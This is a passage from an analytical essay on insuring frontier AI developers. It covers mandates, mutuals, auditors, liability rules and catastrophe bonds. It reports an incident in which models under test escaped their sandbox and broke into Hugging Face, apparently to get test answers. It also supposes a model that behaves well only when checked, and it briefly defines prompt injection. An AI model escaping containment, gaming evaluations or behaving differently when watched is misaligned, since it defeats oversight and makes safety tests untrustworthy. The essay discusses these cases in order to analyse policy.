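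American Nuclear Insurers also benefits from having no competitors, so a quiet decade brings no price war. Its ten-year reserve makes it harder to spend the money that quiet years seem to free up. Trout expects insurers' behaviour to swing less in concentrated markets, and cites nuclear insurance as evidence. The pool's price for each dollar of cover has barely moved since 1981. Premise 6 gives reason to hope for such steadiness, but the steadiness may also mean that nobody has had to think hard about the price, because no rival would profit from a mistake.

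## Compulsory insurance for developers of advanced AI

Premise 7 is that those who create the danger carry insurance. American law requires the owner of a large nuclear reactor to buy it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have no such duty. They can choose whether to buy insurance and insurers can choose whether to offer it, and in 2026 many insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their policies.

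### What insurers cover in 2026

The Insurance Services Office, which grades towns' fire defences, also writes standard wording for insurance policies. Since January 2026 that wording has included optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 groups of insurers have filed to exclude AI, and state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley wants to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

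Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG filed one and said it had no current plans to apply it. Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain such clauses. In September 2026 two researchers at the policy institute RAND, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, published what they had found in insurers' filings, and they had no data on this either. As Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports, they sorted insurers into three groups:

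- Some exclude AI losses. Berkley's exclusion for specialty policies extends to what a company says in public about its AI.
- Some cover AI losses expressly. Munich Re, for example, pays when a model makes too many errors or produces biased or harmful content.
- Most have policies that neither cover nor exclude AI.

RAND inferred the size of the silent group by elimination, so it is an estimate. A customer with a silent policy may well be paid, but probably after a dispute. Silent cover also does little for safety, because an insurer that hasn't priced AI has no reason to inspect it.

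Specialist insurers sell policies of up to $25 million or $50 million. OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own money. Both companies have considered setting up captives, which are insurers they would own themselves.

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, where it went from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year. Abraham is also one of the main critics of the idea that insurers make their customers safer. The two views are compatible, because a market can grow large and profitable without reducing harm.

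### Why the largest risks stay uninsured

A developer has little reason to insure against a disaster that would bankrupt it. The law professor Weil (2026) argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this is why the market won't provide such insurance on its own. Trout adds that developers are racing for customers, that their founders tend to be overconfident, and that much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals.

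Insurers have their own reason to avoid covering AI: they usually expect claims from different customers to be independent, but one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers account for over 80% of the AI systems that businesses use. Their co-author Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a single mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

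Insurers also rarely know which models a customer uses or for what. Developers restrict access to some of the most capable models, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers had been left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Trout asked insurers what they would charge a leading developer for cover against catastrophes. A few specialists might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million.

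| Cover | Yearly premium, % of limit |
|---|---|
| Nuclear liability, site with one reactor, 2025 | 0.22 |
| Cyber, typical | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Technology companies' professional liability, typical | 0.3 to 3 |
| Catastrophes caused by frontier AI, Trout's estimate | 6 to 10 |

If 30% of the premium covers expenses, as in the nuclear calculations, then 6% to 10% would pay for a total loss once every 14 to 24 years per developer. Among five developers, that would mean a total loss every three to five years. Insurers may not expect losses this often, since the price probably includes a large charge for tying up capital and for not knowing the odds. The price also comes from private conversations, not from policies anyone has bought.

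### Trout's two mandates

Trout's answer is to make developers buy cover, but he thinks the obvious way of doing it would achieve little. He compares two designs.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Named catastrophes |
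| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for the named catastrophes |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Only insurers with a strong credit rating, and no captives |

He expects several insurers to compete under the broad mandate. They would underprice to win customers and gather data, and delay assessing how dangerous each customer was. If the law let them, they would exclude failures of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which would satisfy the law without giving any outsider a reason to monitor them.

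Under the narrow mandate, developers would need $2 billion of cover that nobody sells. Trout wants legislators to give them two ways to get it. Developers could form a mutual, which would cost them less because it would return any surplus to them. Otherwise, the state would make insurers offer the cover jointly, through what American law calls a joint underwriting association. Developers would pay more for this cover, which gives them a reason to form the mutual.

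Trout compares the forced pool to the origin of American Nuclear Insurers, but the comparison is inexact because insurers formed the nuclear pools voluntarily. The nuclear precedent shows that insurers will pool a frightening risk when they expect a legal requirement and a limit on their losses, but not what they would do if the state ordered them to pool it.

Other designs shift catastrophic losses away from private insurers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private cover, setting up an industry pool for smaller recurring losses, and having the federal government reinsure extreme ones. This would be easier to set up, but private insurers would have little stake in the disasters that Trout most wants them to prevent.

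### Which developers a mandate would make safer

Most arguments for compulsory insurance start from the fact that some people can't pay for the harm they cause. Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Using 2025 figures, he thought the smaller start-ups would go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors.

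Compulsory cover can make things worse when a company could pay for the damage itself. Suppose a $10 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, preventing $20 million of expected harm a year.

- A developer worth $500 billion, without insurance, would save $20 million and buy the precaution.
- A developer worth $500 million could lose only that much. It would save $5 million and not buy it.
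- If both had to buy $2 billion of cover, and the insurer cut the premium by $20 million for anyone who took the precaution, both would buy it.
- If the insurer couldn't tell who had taken the precaution, neither would.

The mandate gives the small developer more reason to take care if the insurer can observe its care, and gives the large one less reason if the insurer can't. Shavell reached the same conclusion about compulsory insurance in general. Trout would impose his mandate on the leading developers, for whom this argument is weakest, and he accepts that insurance would do little about their judgment-proofness.

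His case for binding them rests on other failings. The $500 billion developer buys the precaution only if it judges the odds correctly, and a company that has never had a disaster may think the chance is 0.1% instead of 2%. It might also skip the precaution to keep a rival from launching first. A premium turns a distant possibility into a yearly bill. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that a bill corrects overconfidence in companies this large, and a $120 million premium is small for a company with hundreds of billions in yearly revenue.

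Weil argues that the largest possible harms far exceed what any AI company is worth. He is right about the worst cases, but $2 billion of cover would add little in them. A mandate of this size should help most when a disaster costs up to a few billion dollars and the developer couldn't otherwise pay for it. For the largest developers, nearly all the benefit would have to come from what the insurer does besides paying claims.

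### A mutual owned by rivals

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) is the most recent proposal for a mutual. It argues that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI's risks, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, and its members would review one another's incidents and jointly fund safety research.

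All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would presumably benefit if more companies had to buy it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) includes a note saying that Trout finished the research before he joined AIUC and that the company did not fund it. AIUC also led the report by Trout and colleagues, though the report's 37 authors include critics of AI companies as well as employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weil and RAND's Romanosky are also among them. Much of the writing on this subject therefore comes from a small, overlapping group of people.

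Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the reactor owners' mutual, is the obvious model, but a mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members. This would give each member more reason to take precautions. If five equal members insure one another fully, each keeps a fifth of the savings from its own precautions, compared with a sixtieth in a mutual of sixty. Five chief executives can also easily meet to discuss whose safety tests were worst.

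A mutual with only five developers would also spread losses badly. If one member had a $2 billion loss and the mutual had no savings or reinsurance, each member would owe $400 million, compared with about $33 million each in a mutual of sixty. A start-up might not have $400 million, so the mutual would need large reserves or strict membership rules, and strict rules would favour the companies that wrote them.

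The members would also be fierce competitors. Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) points out that many of the largest American law firms compete hard and still insure one another through mutuals. But Trout wants rival developers to lend the mutual their engineers, as reactor owners do for inspections, and checking how a developer trains and contains its models could expose its most valuable secrets. The members would need rules about what those engineers could take back to their employers, and legal advice on antitrust.

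### What the insurer would do each year

Nobody has yet run such an insurer, so any description of its routine has to draw on proposals and on what specialists already do for smaller customers. The rough outline that follows combines suggestions from Weil, Trout and their co-authors.

1. Before the policy starts, the insurer looks at how much computing power the developer used to train its models, how the models did in tests of dangerous abilities and of safety, and who can use them. It charges more where the answers are unclear.
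2. It writes conditions into the policy. For example, it might require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model that reads it.
3. During the year, it sends in auditors, or has specialists attack the models to find weaknesses. AIUC already requires certification under its own standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter.
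4. If the developer starts a large new training run, lets anyone download a model, or discovers an ability the tests missed, the insurer reassesses the risk.
5. After an incident, engineers investigate. For a large claim, the developer has to supply a technical report on the cause before the insurer settles.
6. At the end of the year, the insurer adjusts the premium for what the developer actually did, as workers' compensation insurers do once they know the year's payroll. It also contributes to shared safety research.

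The premiums would probably be enough to pay for inspection. Each developer would pay $120 million a year if the premium were 6% of a $2 billion limit. If the insurer spent 5% of that on inspection, as the nuclear pools did in the 1950s, it would have $6 million for each developer. If it spent 41%, as boiler insurers did around 1940, it would have $49 million. By comparison, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spent about $1.5 million per site.

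The incident reviews might be the most useful part. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models in a sealed environment, with the models' safeguards switched off. According to CSIS, the models found an unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide one when CSIS wrote.

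Nobody was required to hold an independent investigation of the incident. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, and European rules don't require an outside investigation. Public knowledge of the incident comes from voluntary inquiries, which left important questions open. An insurer could have required access to the logs as a condition of cover.

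But the insurer would have had to want them. The models took no customer data, so the claim might have been small, and an insurer that looks only at claims would have had little reason to investigate further. A specialist with $2 billion at stake should treat the breakout as a near miss, much as engineers treated reactor faults that did not lead to a meltdown. A general insurer might give it to someone who already has too much to do, which is how one insider described the likely response to Trout.

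### Insurers or licensed auditors

American legislators have mostly favoured a different kind of private monitor, the independent verification organisation. The state licenses these organisations to audit developers against safety goals that it sets. The nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea and sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends it.

Weil objects that the developer would usually choose and pay its auditor. Strict auditors would lose customers to lenient ones, just as credit-rating agencies competed to approve bad mortgage securities before 2008. The state could revoke a lenient auditor's licence only if its staff could judge the technical work, and the plan exists because governments are short of such people. Some bills would also protect certified developers from lawsuits, which would give them a reason to do only what the certificate required.

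He would replace the auditor with an insurer. Suppose approving a reckless developer adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $500 million claim. Approval then adds $5 million a year to the insurer's expected claims, while an auditor loses nothing until there is a scandal. The insurer could still hire the auditor's experts, but they would then work for a company with a financial reason to want the right answer.

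Supporters of licensed auditors often point to Underwriters Laboratories, where manufacturers pay to have their own products tested. Weil replies that insurers founded it and that it earned its reputation while insurers were funding it. He thinks manufacturers can safely pay now because the people a product such as a toaster might injure are the ones who buy it. AI can harm people who aren't customers of anyone involved.

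But developers, too, would choose and pay their insurers. An insurer that ignored the extra percentage point of risk could charge $5 million less than a careful rival, and would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim from it. Cyber insurers have been cutting prices in this way while their losses grew. Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate, whereas Trout wants a single insurer so that competition can't push them down. The evidence from boilers, fire and cyber attacks better supports Trout's view, although a monopolist could grow careless for other reasons.

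Weil also concedes that an insurer loses at most its policy limit, so for the most extreme catastrophes it has no more at stake than an auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

The two plans are easy to combine. CSIS wants insurers to use licensed auditors' findings, and Weil says that a bill requiring auditors could be amended to add insurance. The important choice is whom the auditor answers to, because an auditor hired by an insurer with a large sum at stake has more reason to be strict than one hired by the developer.

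### Why the insurer needs strict liability behind it

Under strict liability, insurers have less to gain from hiding a customer's carelessness, and the choice of rule matters even more if there is only one insurer. Under the ordinary negligence rule, courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with others in its industry. Suppose one of five developers invents a better way to contain models during testing. If the others don't adopt it, a court may later find them careless. An insurer that covers all five could therefore lose money when one of them improves, and Trout warns that a monopoly insurer might resist research that raises the industry's standards. Strict liability removes this problem because the insurer pays for the other four developers' accidents whether or not they were careless.

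*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also recommends combining strict liability for some AI harms with compulsory insurance for certain uses. The usual argument for strict liability is that AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove what went wrong. According to an abstract on LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld argues that this reasoning is biased toward strict liability because it leaves something out.

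Strict liability would also make cover more expensive because insurers would pay claims more often, and they are already reluctant to sell such cover. Trout suggests making the developer the only party liable for a catastrophe, as the law effectively does with reactor owners. Insurers could then commit their capital to one policy instead of keeping some back for claims against each supplier and customer.

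Insurers might lobby to weaken the law, though Trout thinks the danger is modest. He cites a study that found little sign that insurers drove American limits on lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that courts tend to award more when they know a defendant is insured. But British boiler insurers did help defeat compulsory inspection, so lawmakers who make insurance compulsory should probably not assume that insurers will support stricter rules.

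### Pricing disasters without past losses

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. They say cyber insurers competed more on price than on security, even with years of claims to learn from.

Claims over current AI systems may not help insurers estimate the risk of a disaster much either. RAND found that 60% of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned copyright or how developers had trained their models, while 84% of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or faked media. An insurer could collect thousands of such cases and still know little about the chance that a model helps someone attack a power grid.

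Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellite launches before any had taken place, and reactors before any had melted down. They need only a price at which they are willing to provide coverage. He sees a benefit in charging extra for ambiguity, because developers could then lower their premiums by letting outsiders examine their models.

The reactor example supports him less than it seems, since that price may have been mainly a charge for capital. An insurer can survive by charging everyone the same high price, but that gives nobody a reason to be careful. Michigan's fuel tank insurers reduced leaks because they knew old steel tanks leak more. AI insurers would need equally informative evidence, and nobody yet knows whether a model's test scores predict catastrophes.

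Trout accepts that premiums would be crude, but argues that an insurer that can't measure how careful a developer is can still charge according to how many people use the developer's models and for what. Developers would then pay more for releasing risky systems widely, which might slow them down even if it didn't make each system safer. The insurer can also require particular safeguards without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. Trout adds that a government agency would have the same trouble measuring the risk.

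In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The resulting figures might be badly wrong, but insurers have coped better with dangers they had to quantify.

### Models that change within the year

Liability policies usually last a year. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of its policy, and claims from the previous year would involve a much weaker agent.

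Weil would insure the developer rather than each model, with the reassessments described above whenever something important changes. Most insurance already works this way. For example, a factory owner who starts storing explosives has to tell the insurer. The arrangement depends on developers reporting changes promptly. They would also have to report incidents before release, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

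Trout and colleagues propose basing premiums on tests of the current model instead of on past claims. They concede that conventional statistics will always lag behind, and they expect data on past losses to lose its value quickly. The insurer would then depend heavily on its own testers, since it would have no long claims record to check their results against.

### Scarce expertise and the role of the state

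Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Trout sees this as a reason to prefer a mutual, which could borrow its members' staff. An insurer could also hire independent evaluators, as Weil suggests, but it would compete for them with developers, auditors and governments. Borrowed engineers would know the subject but have conflicts of interest, since some would hope to work for the company they were inspecting and all would know that its engineers might soon inspect their own employer.

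Trout thinks the worry that governments might never learn to do the job themselves if insurers did it well is well warranted. He also points out that private rules sometimes lead to public ones, as when American insurers lobbied for airbags, and that the threat of government action can make private bodies stricter.

Private boiler inspection probably delayed a British law, whereas INPO and NEIL worked alongside a federal regulator that could close a plant. An AI mutual without such a regulator would be more like the investment banks that assessed their own risks before 2008.

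Under Weil's plan, the state would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not judge whether a model was safe. That would be sensible for a government with few experts, but the government could not tell whether the insurer was doing its job. Someone in government would therefore still need to understand the tests.

### Where developers, legislators and insurers stand

Developers have asked for some regulation. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reported in October that the company had shown members of Congress a draft bill it had written on AI safety and security. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again)*. Sellers thinks the company's position on liability may matter most to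 insurers. Weil says that some developers are open to well-designed requirements and that AI companies are already buying cover for agents. That falls well short of agreeing to buy $2 billion of catastrophe cover. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the report that suggests a mutual, but they did not speak for their employers.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, who would also report to federal overseers. A Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five such auditors in a trial from July 2027. Audits would be voluntary, and a certificate would help companies in court. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed this year. Illinois and New York require outside audits but don't license the auditors. None of these measures requires anyone to cover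 losses if an audit proves wrong.

The European Union is no further ahead. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability law in 2025, so a European insurer would have to work with different liability rules in each country.

Insurers are still moving mainly toward excluding AI from coverage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described them in July as preparing to do so, and the Insurance Services Office has been drafting further exclusions for AI agents. However, Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers excluded AI broadly.

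Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents, if they cooperate on data, standards and testing. But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, the losses that would follow if a major developer's model failed everywhere at once. They would leave the worst of these losses to special institutions, perhaps including a mutual owned by the developers. No developer has to join a mutual, so if some form one, those that most need monitoring can stay out.

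## Losses too large for any insurer to pay

Trout and colleagues would leave the worst AI losses to special institutions because they don't think ordinary insurers could pay for them. So even people who want more AI insurance admit that premise 8, that the insurer can pay the loss, fails for the worst losses. At least one company that would need the cover seems to agree.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. American companies must disclose their risks to investors when they do this, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) devotes about 90 pages to them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The company wrote that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that a single insurer, or even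 the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

The prospectus is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits. It is better evidence about what insurers can pay, since it matches what insurers told Trout.

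Anthropic could pay far more than its insurers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had about $131 billion on hand, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It could therefore probably pay a $20 billion judgment today, which was in doubt based on Trout's 2025 figures. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit.

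### What makes a risk insurable

Insurability is the degree to which insurers can price, spread and pay for a risk. Textbooks word the criteria differently, but most of them ask whether:

- many customers face similar risks, and their losses come independently
- people can agree that a loss has happened and how large it is
- the loss is an accident, and nobody chooses it
- the insurer can estimate how often losses happen and what they cost
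- the worst loss would not ruin the insurer
- customers will pay the premium that results

An insurer's total claims are easier to predict when its customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million this year. The insurer should expect $100 million in claims. If the losses are independent, the typical swing around that figure is L√(np(1 − p)), or about $10 million, where L is the loss, n the number of customers and p the chance for each. The insurer would therefore nearly always have enough with $130 million.

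Now suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model and lose the money only if that model fails. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average, but it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one, so it needs $10 billion ready. If investors want 5% a year for tying that money up, the insurer has to collect another $500 million a year, and each customer's annual premium rises from a little over $10,000 to about $60,000. Many customers would refuse, and the insurer would stop offering the cover.

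The table applies the criteria to four disasters.

| | Reactor accident | Terrorist attack | AI-assisted pandemic | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | Mostly | Partly, since one plot can hit several targets | No | No |
| Agreed size and cause | Mostly, though cancers are hard to trace | Yes | Deaths yes, the AI's part perhaps not | Nobody left to agree |
| Accidental | Yes | No | Perhaps not | Either |
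| Chance can be estimated | Roughly | Poorly | Hardly | Experts differ enormously |
| Insurers could pay | A small part | Up to some tens of billions | A few per cent | No |

A reactor accident comes closest to meeting the criteria, and American insurers still cover only the bottom layer of the loss.

Terrorists choose their targets, so an insurer can't treat attacks as random. If one landlord puts up barriers, the attackers may pick the building next door. This makes the odds of an attack hard to estimate, which is why insurers stopped covering terrorism after 11 September.

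A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would fail nearly every criterion for insurability. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The world's reinsurers have about $705 billion in total capital, enough to cover about 4% of that loss. Victims would also have to prove that the model had made a difference, even though the person who used it might be dead or unknown.

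Insurers would also have no record from which to price a loss this large. They struggled to price even ordinary hacking, which happens every day. The Institute for Law & AI says this was partly because victims mostly had no duty to report attacks and kept them quiet to protect their reputations. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS argues that underwriters could then price the risk but still had no way to verify customers' security, which would have let them reduce it.

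Semafor is more hopeful and treats cyber insurance as a roadmap for insuring AI. But cyber insurers adapted partly by narrowing their coverage. If AI insurers do the same, the market will recover but still won't cover the largest losses.

There are at least some estimates of the chance of human extinction. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes an event on that scale, and a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance at 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put it at more than 50%. An insurer could hardly set a price from estimates this far apart, and it would have no reason to set one.

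### A trillion-dollar loss and a $2 billion policy

Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit has an expected payout of $2 million a year, so its financial incentive to prevent the disaster is 0.2% of society's.

If a disaster would cause a loss of X and the insurer has a smaller limit K, the insurer has K/X of society's reason to act. This fraction does not depend on how likely the disaster is, so better forecasts would not change it.

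| Total loss | Share that falls on an insurer with a $2 billion limit |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 100% |
| $20 billion | 10% |
| $125 billion (Friedman's figure for Hurricane Katrina) | 1.6% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the United States) | 0.01% |
| Human extinction | 0% |

Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. It would be worth up to $500 million a year to society and $1 million a year to the insurer, which might be enough to pay for a few engineers. If the insurer has bought reinsurance for half the policy, the precaution is worth only $500,000 a year to it.

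The insurer's managers would also have little reason to think about this disaster. A premium of 6% of the limit would bring in $120 million a year, of which $2 million would be for the trillion-dollar disaster. Nearly all the claims they expect to pay would come from smaller accidents, so they would send their inspectors to look for the causes of those.

If the developer has $131 billion and the disaster would take all of it, its expected loss is $131 million a year, about 65 times the insurer's. So for the very largest losses, the case for an insurer can't rest on how much it would pay. The insurer would have to notice things that the developer's own managers would rather not think about, even though the insurer's expected loss would barely show in its accounts.

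Insurers have no financial stake in human extinction, because no one would be left to claim or to pay. An insurer could sell extinction cover for a dollar and never lose money on it. Its staff have every personal reason to care, since they would die too, but their budgets and bonuses would not reflect that.

### Whether preventing small accidents prevents large ones

The main reply is that an insurer will prevent many of the largest disasters, even if it doesn't care about them, while looking for accidents it would have to pay for. Hartford's inspectors were guarding a few thousand dollars of cover, but they protected whole factories and their workers. Reti and Weil make the same claim for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They expect better safety standards to make extinction less likely, along with insured disasters.

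An insurer's incentive to prevent smaller accidents also protects against disasters too large for it to pay when the same weakness can cause both and luck decides the size. Suppose the weakness behind the trillion-dollar disaster also creates a 1 in 20 chance each year of a $500 million accident. The insurer now expects to pay $25 million a year for the smaller accident and $2 million for the larger one. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves both risks would save the insurer $13.5 million a year in expected claims, so the insurer would insist on it. That would also cut the expected losses that the insurer would not pay by $499 million a year.

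The insurer's incentive to ask for a precaution can be too weak when the precaution is expensive. Suppose another precaution would remove 90% of both risks for $100 million a year. It would be worth $922.5 million to society but would save the insurer only about $24 million, so the insurer wouldn't ask for it.

This matters because the strongest precaution an AI developer can take is probably to hold a model back. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay, restrict or cancel a release, and that doing so could damage its competitive position. A delay of a few months could cost a developer billions of dollars in sales. An insurer with $2 billion at risk could almost never justify demanding such a delay, even when society clearly should demand it.

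The reply also fails when large accidents have different causes from small ones. BP's managers at the Texas City refinery reduced slips and falls, but this did nothing to prevent explosions. An AI insurer that learns from today's lawsuits will become good at judging copyright risk, but inspecting a developer's book licences will not stop anyone from using its model to make a virus.

In a worse case, fixing the small problem hides the large one. Suppose a developer trains its model until testers can no longer catch it misbehaving. Claims fall and the insurer lowers the premium. If the model has only learned to behave when someone seems to be checking, the danger remains, and the good claims record makes it harder to see.

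Some disasters may also come without smaller incidents first. A boiler insurer sees hundreds of cracked plates for every explosion, but the first pathogen that someone designs with an AI model's help might be the one that spreads.

The reply seems strongest for containment failures, such as the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A sealed environment that can't contain today's models probably won't contain more dangerous ones either, and a cheap fix now would help with both. I would not extend the reply much further without evidence, and there is none yet for AI.

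### Higher damages for near misses

If courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe, they could charge for the risk beforehand. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm through conduct that also risked an uninsurable one, the court should add punitive damages (sums beyond what the victim lost) to reflect the larger risk.

To make a developer face the whole expected loss, the extra damages for a near miss have to equal the yearly expected loss that nobody could collect, divided by the yearly chance of a near miss that ends in court. In the running example, that uncollectible loss is about $1 billion a year. If near misses reach court once every ten years, each should cost the developer about $10 billion extra. If they reach court once a century, each should cost about $100 billion, which few developers could pay, so the court would again face damages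 too large to collect.

This remedy works even for extinction, because the developer pays while everyone is still alive, which gives it an advantage over any remedy that applies only after a disaster.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections:

- Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process.
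- Smaller harms that go along with the uninsurable ones may be hard to find.
- Judges and juries would be guessing at the odds, and would leave out much of what experts know.
- The signal would be so noisy that developers might rather spend the money on lawyers than on safety.

The constitutional objection looks the most serious in the United States. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If a break-in did $5 million of damage, the limit would be around $45 million, less than 1% of $10 billion.

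Large damages would also give a developer a strong reason to hide its near misses. Reactor owners learned from one another's small failures largely because reporting one did not ruin them. Many American states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the developer's insurer would often have no more at stake than before. In those states, punitive damages might make the developer more careful, but they would not give anyone outside the company a reason to watch it.

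### Making rivals pay what a bankrupt developer cannot

Friedman's proposal would give the other developers that reason by making them cover the remainder if one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the customers of an insurer that has failed.

Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also uses a formula to set what banks pay. Friedman expects the developers to start monitoring one another, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual. He suggests that the law include an antitrust exemption to allow this.

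Suppose five developers can each pay $100 billion, and one causes the $1 trillion disaster. The victims would get $100 billion under ordinary law and $500 billion under Friedman's plan, which would ruin all five companies. If each developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing the disaster, the plan would give each one an expected loss of $400 million a year from its four rivals.

The history of nuclear power gives some reason to think that would be enough. Reactor owners did not police one another over an expected $17,500 a year per reactor, but they did when their whole business was threatened, and $400 million a year is closer to that kind of threat.

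Spreading the cost among rivals could make a developer more careless. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the developer has exhausted its own money. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and models to someone less scrupulous. So he also considers having rivals pay above a fixed dollar amount or a percentage of the company's means, or leaving the choice to an official. The rivals' money could also be a loan. He argues that the cost of any remaining carelessness would at least fall on the rivals, who can do something about it, rather than on the public.

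He says less, or nothing, about three other difficulties. His formula is based on a developer's size, so a developer could lower its share by shrinking without becoming more careful. Developers guard their methods closely, so a rival may not be able to see the danger it would have to pay for. The money could also be gone when victims need it, because a disaster that ruined one AI company would probably wipe out much of the others' market value.

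Friedman stresses that the plan depends on ordinary liability law. The others have no reason to fear liability if courts rarely find the developer responsible, or if the disaster is extinction.

### Selling the risk to investors

Reti and Weil propose to find more money outside the insurance industry, with catastrophe bonds. Insurers and reinsurers already use these for hurricanes and earthquakes. For AI they would work like this:

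1. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors such as hedge funds and keeps their money in safe assets.
2. Each year the developer pays the investors a high rate of interest, which does the job of a premium.
3. If a disaster that fits the bond's definition happens, the separate company uses the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. If no such disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

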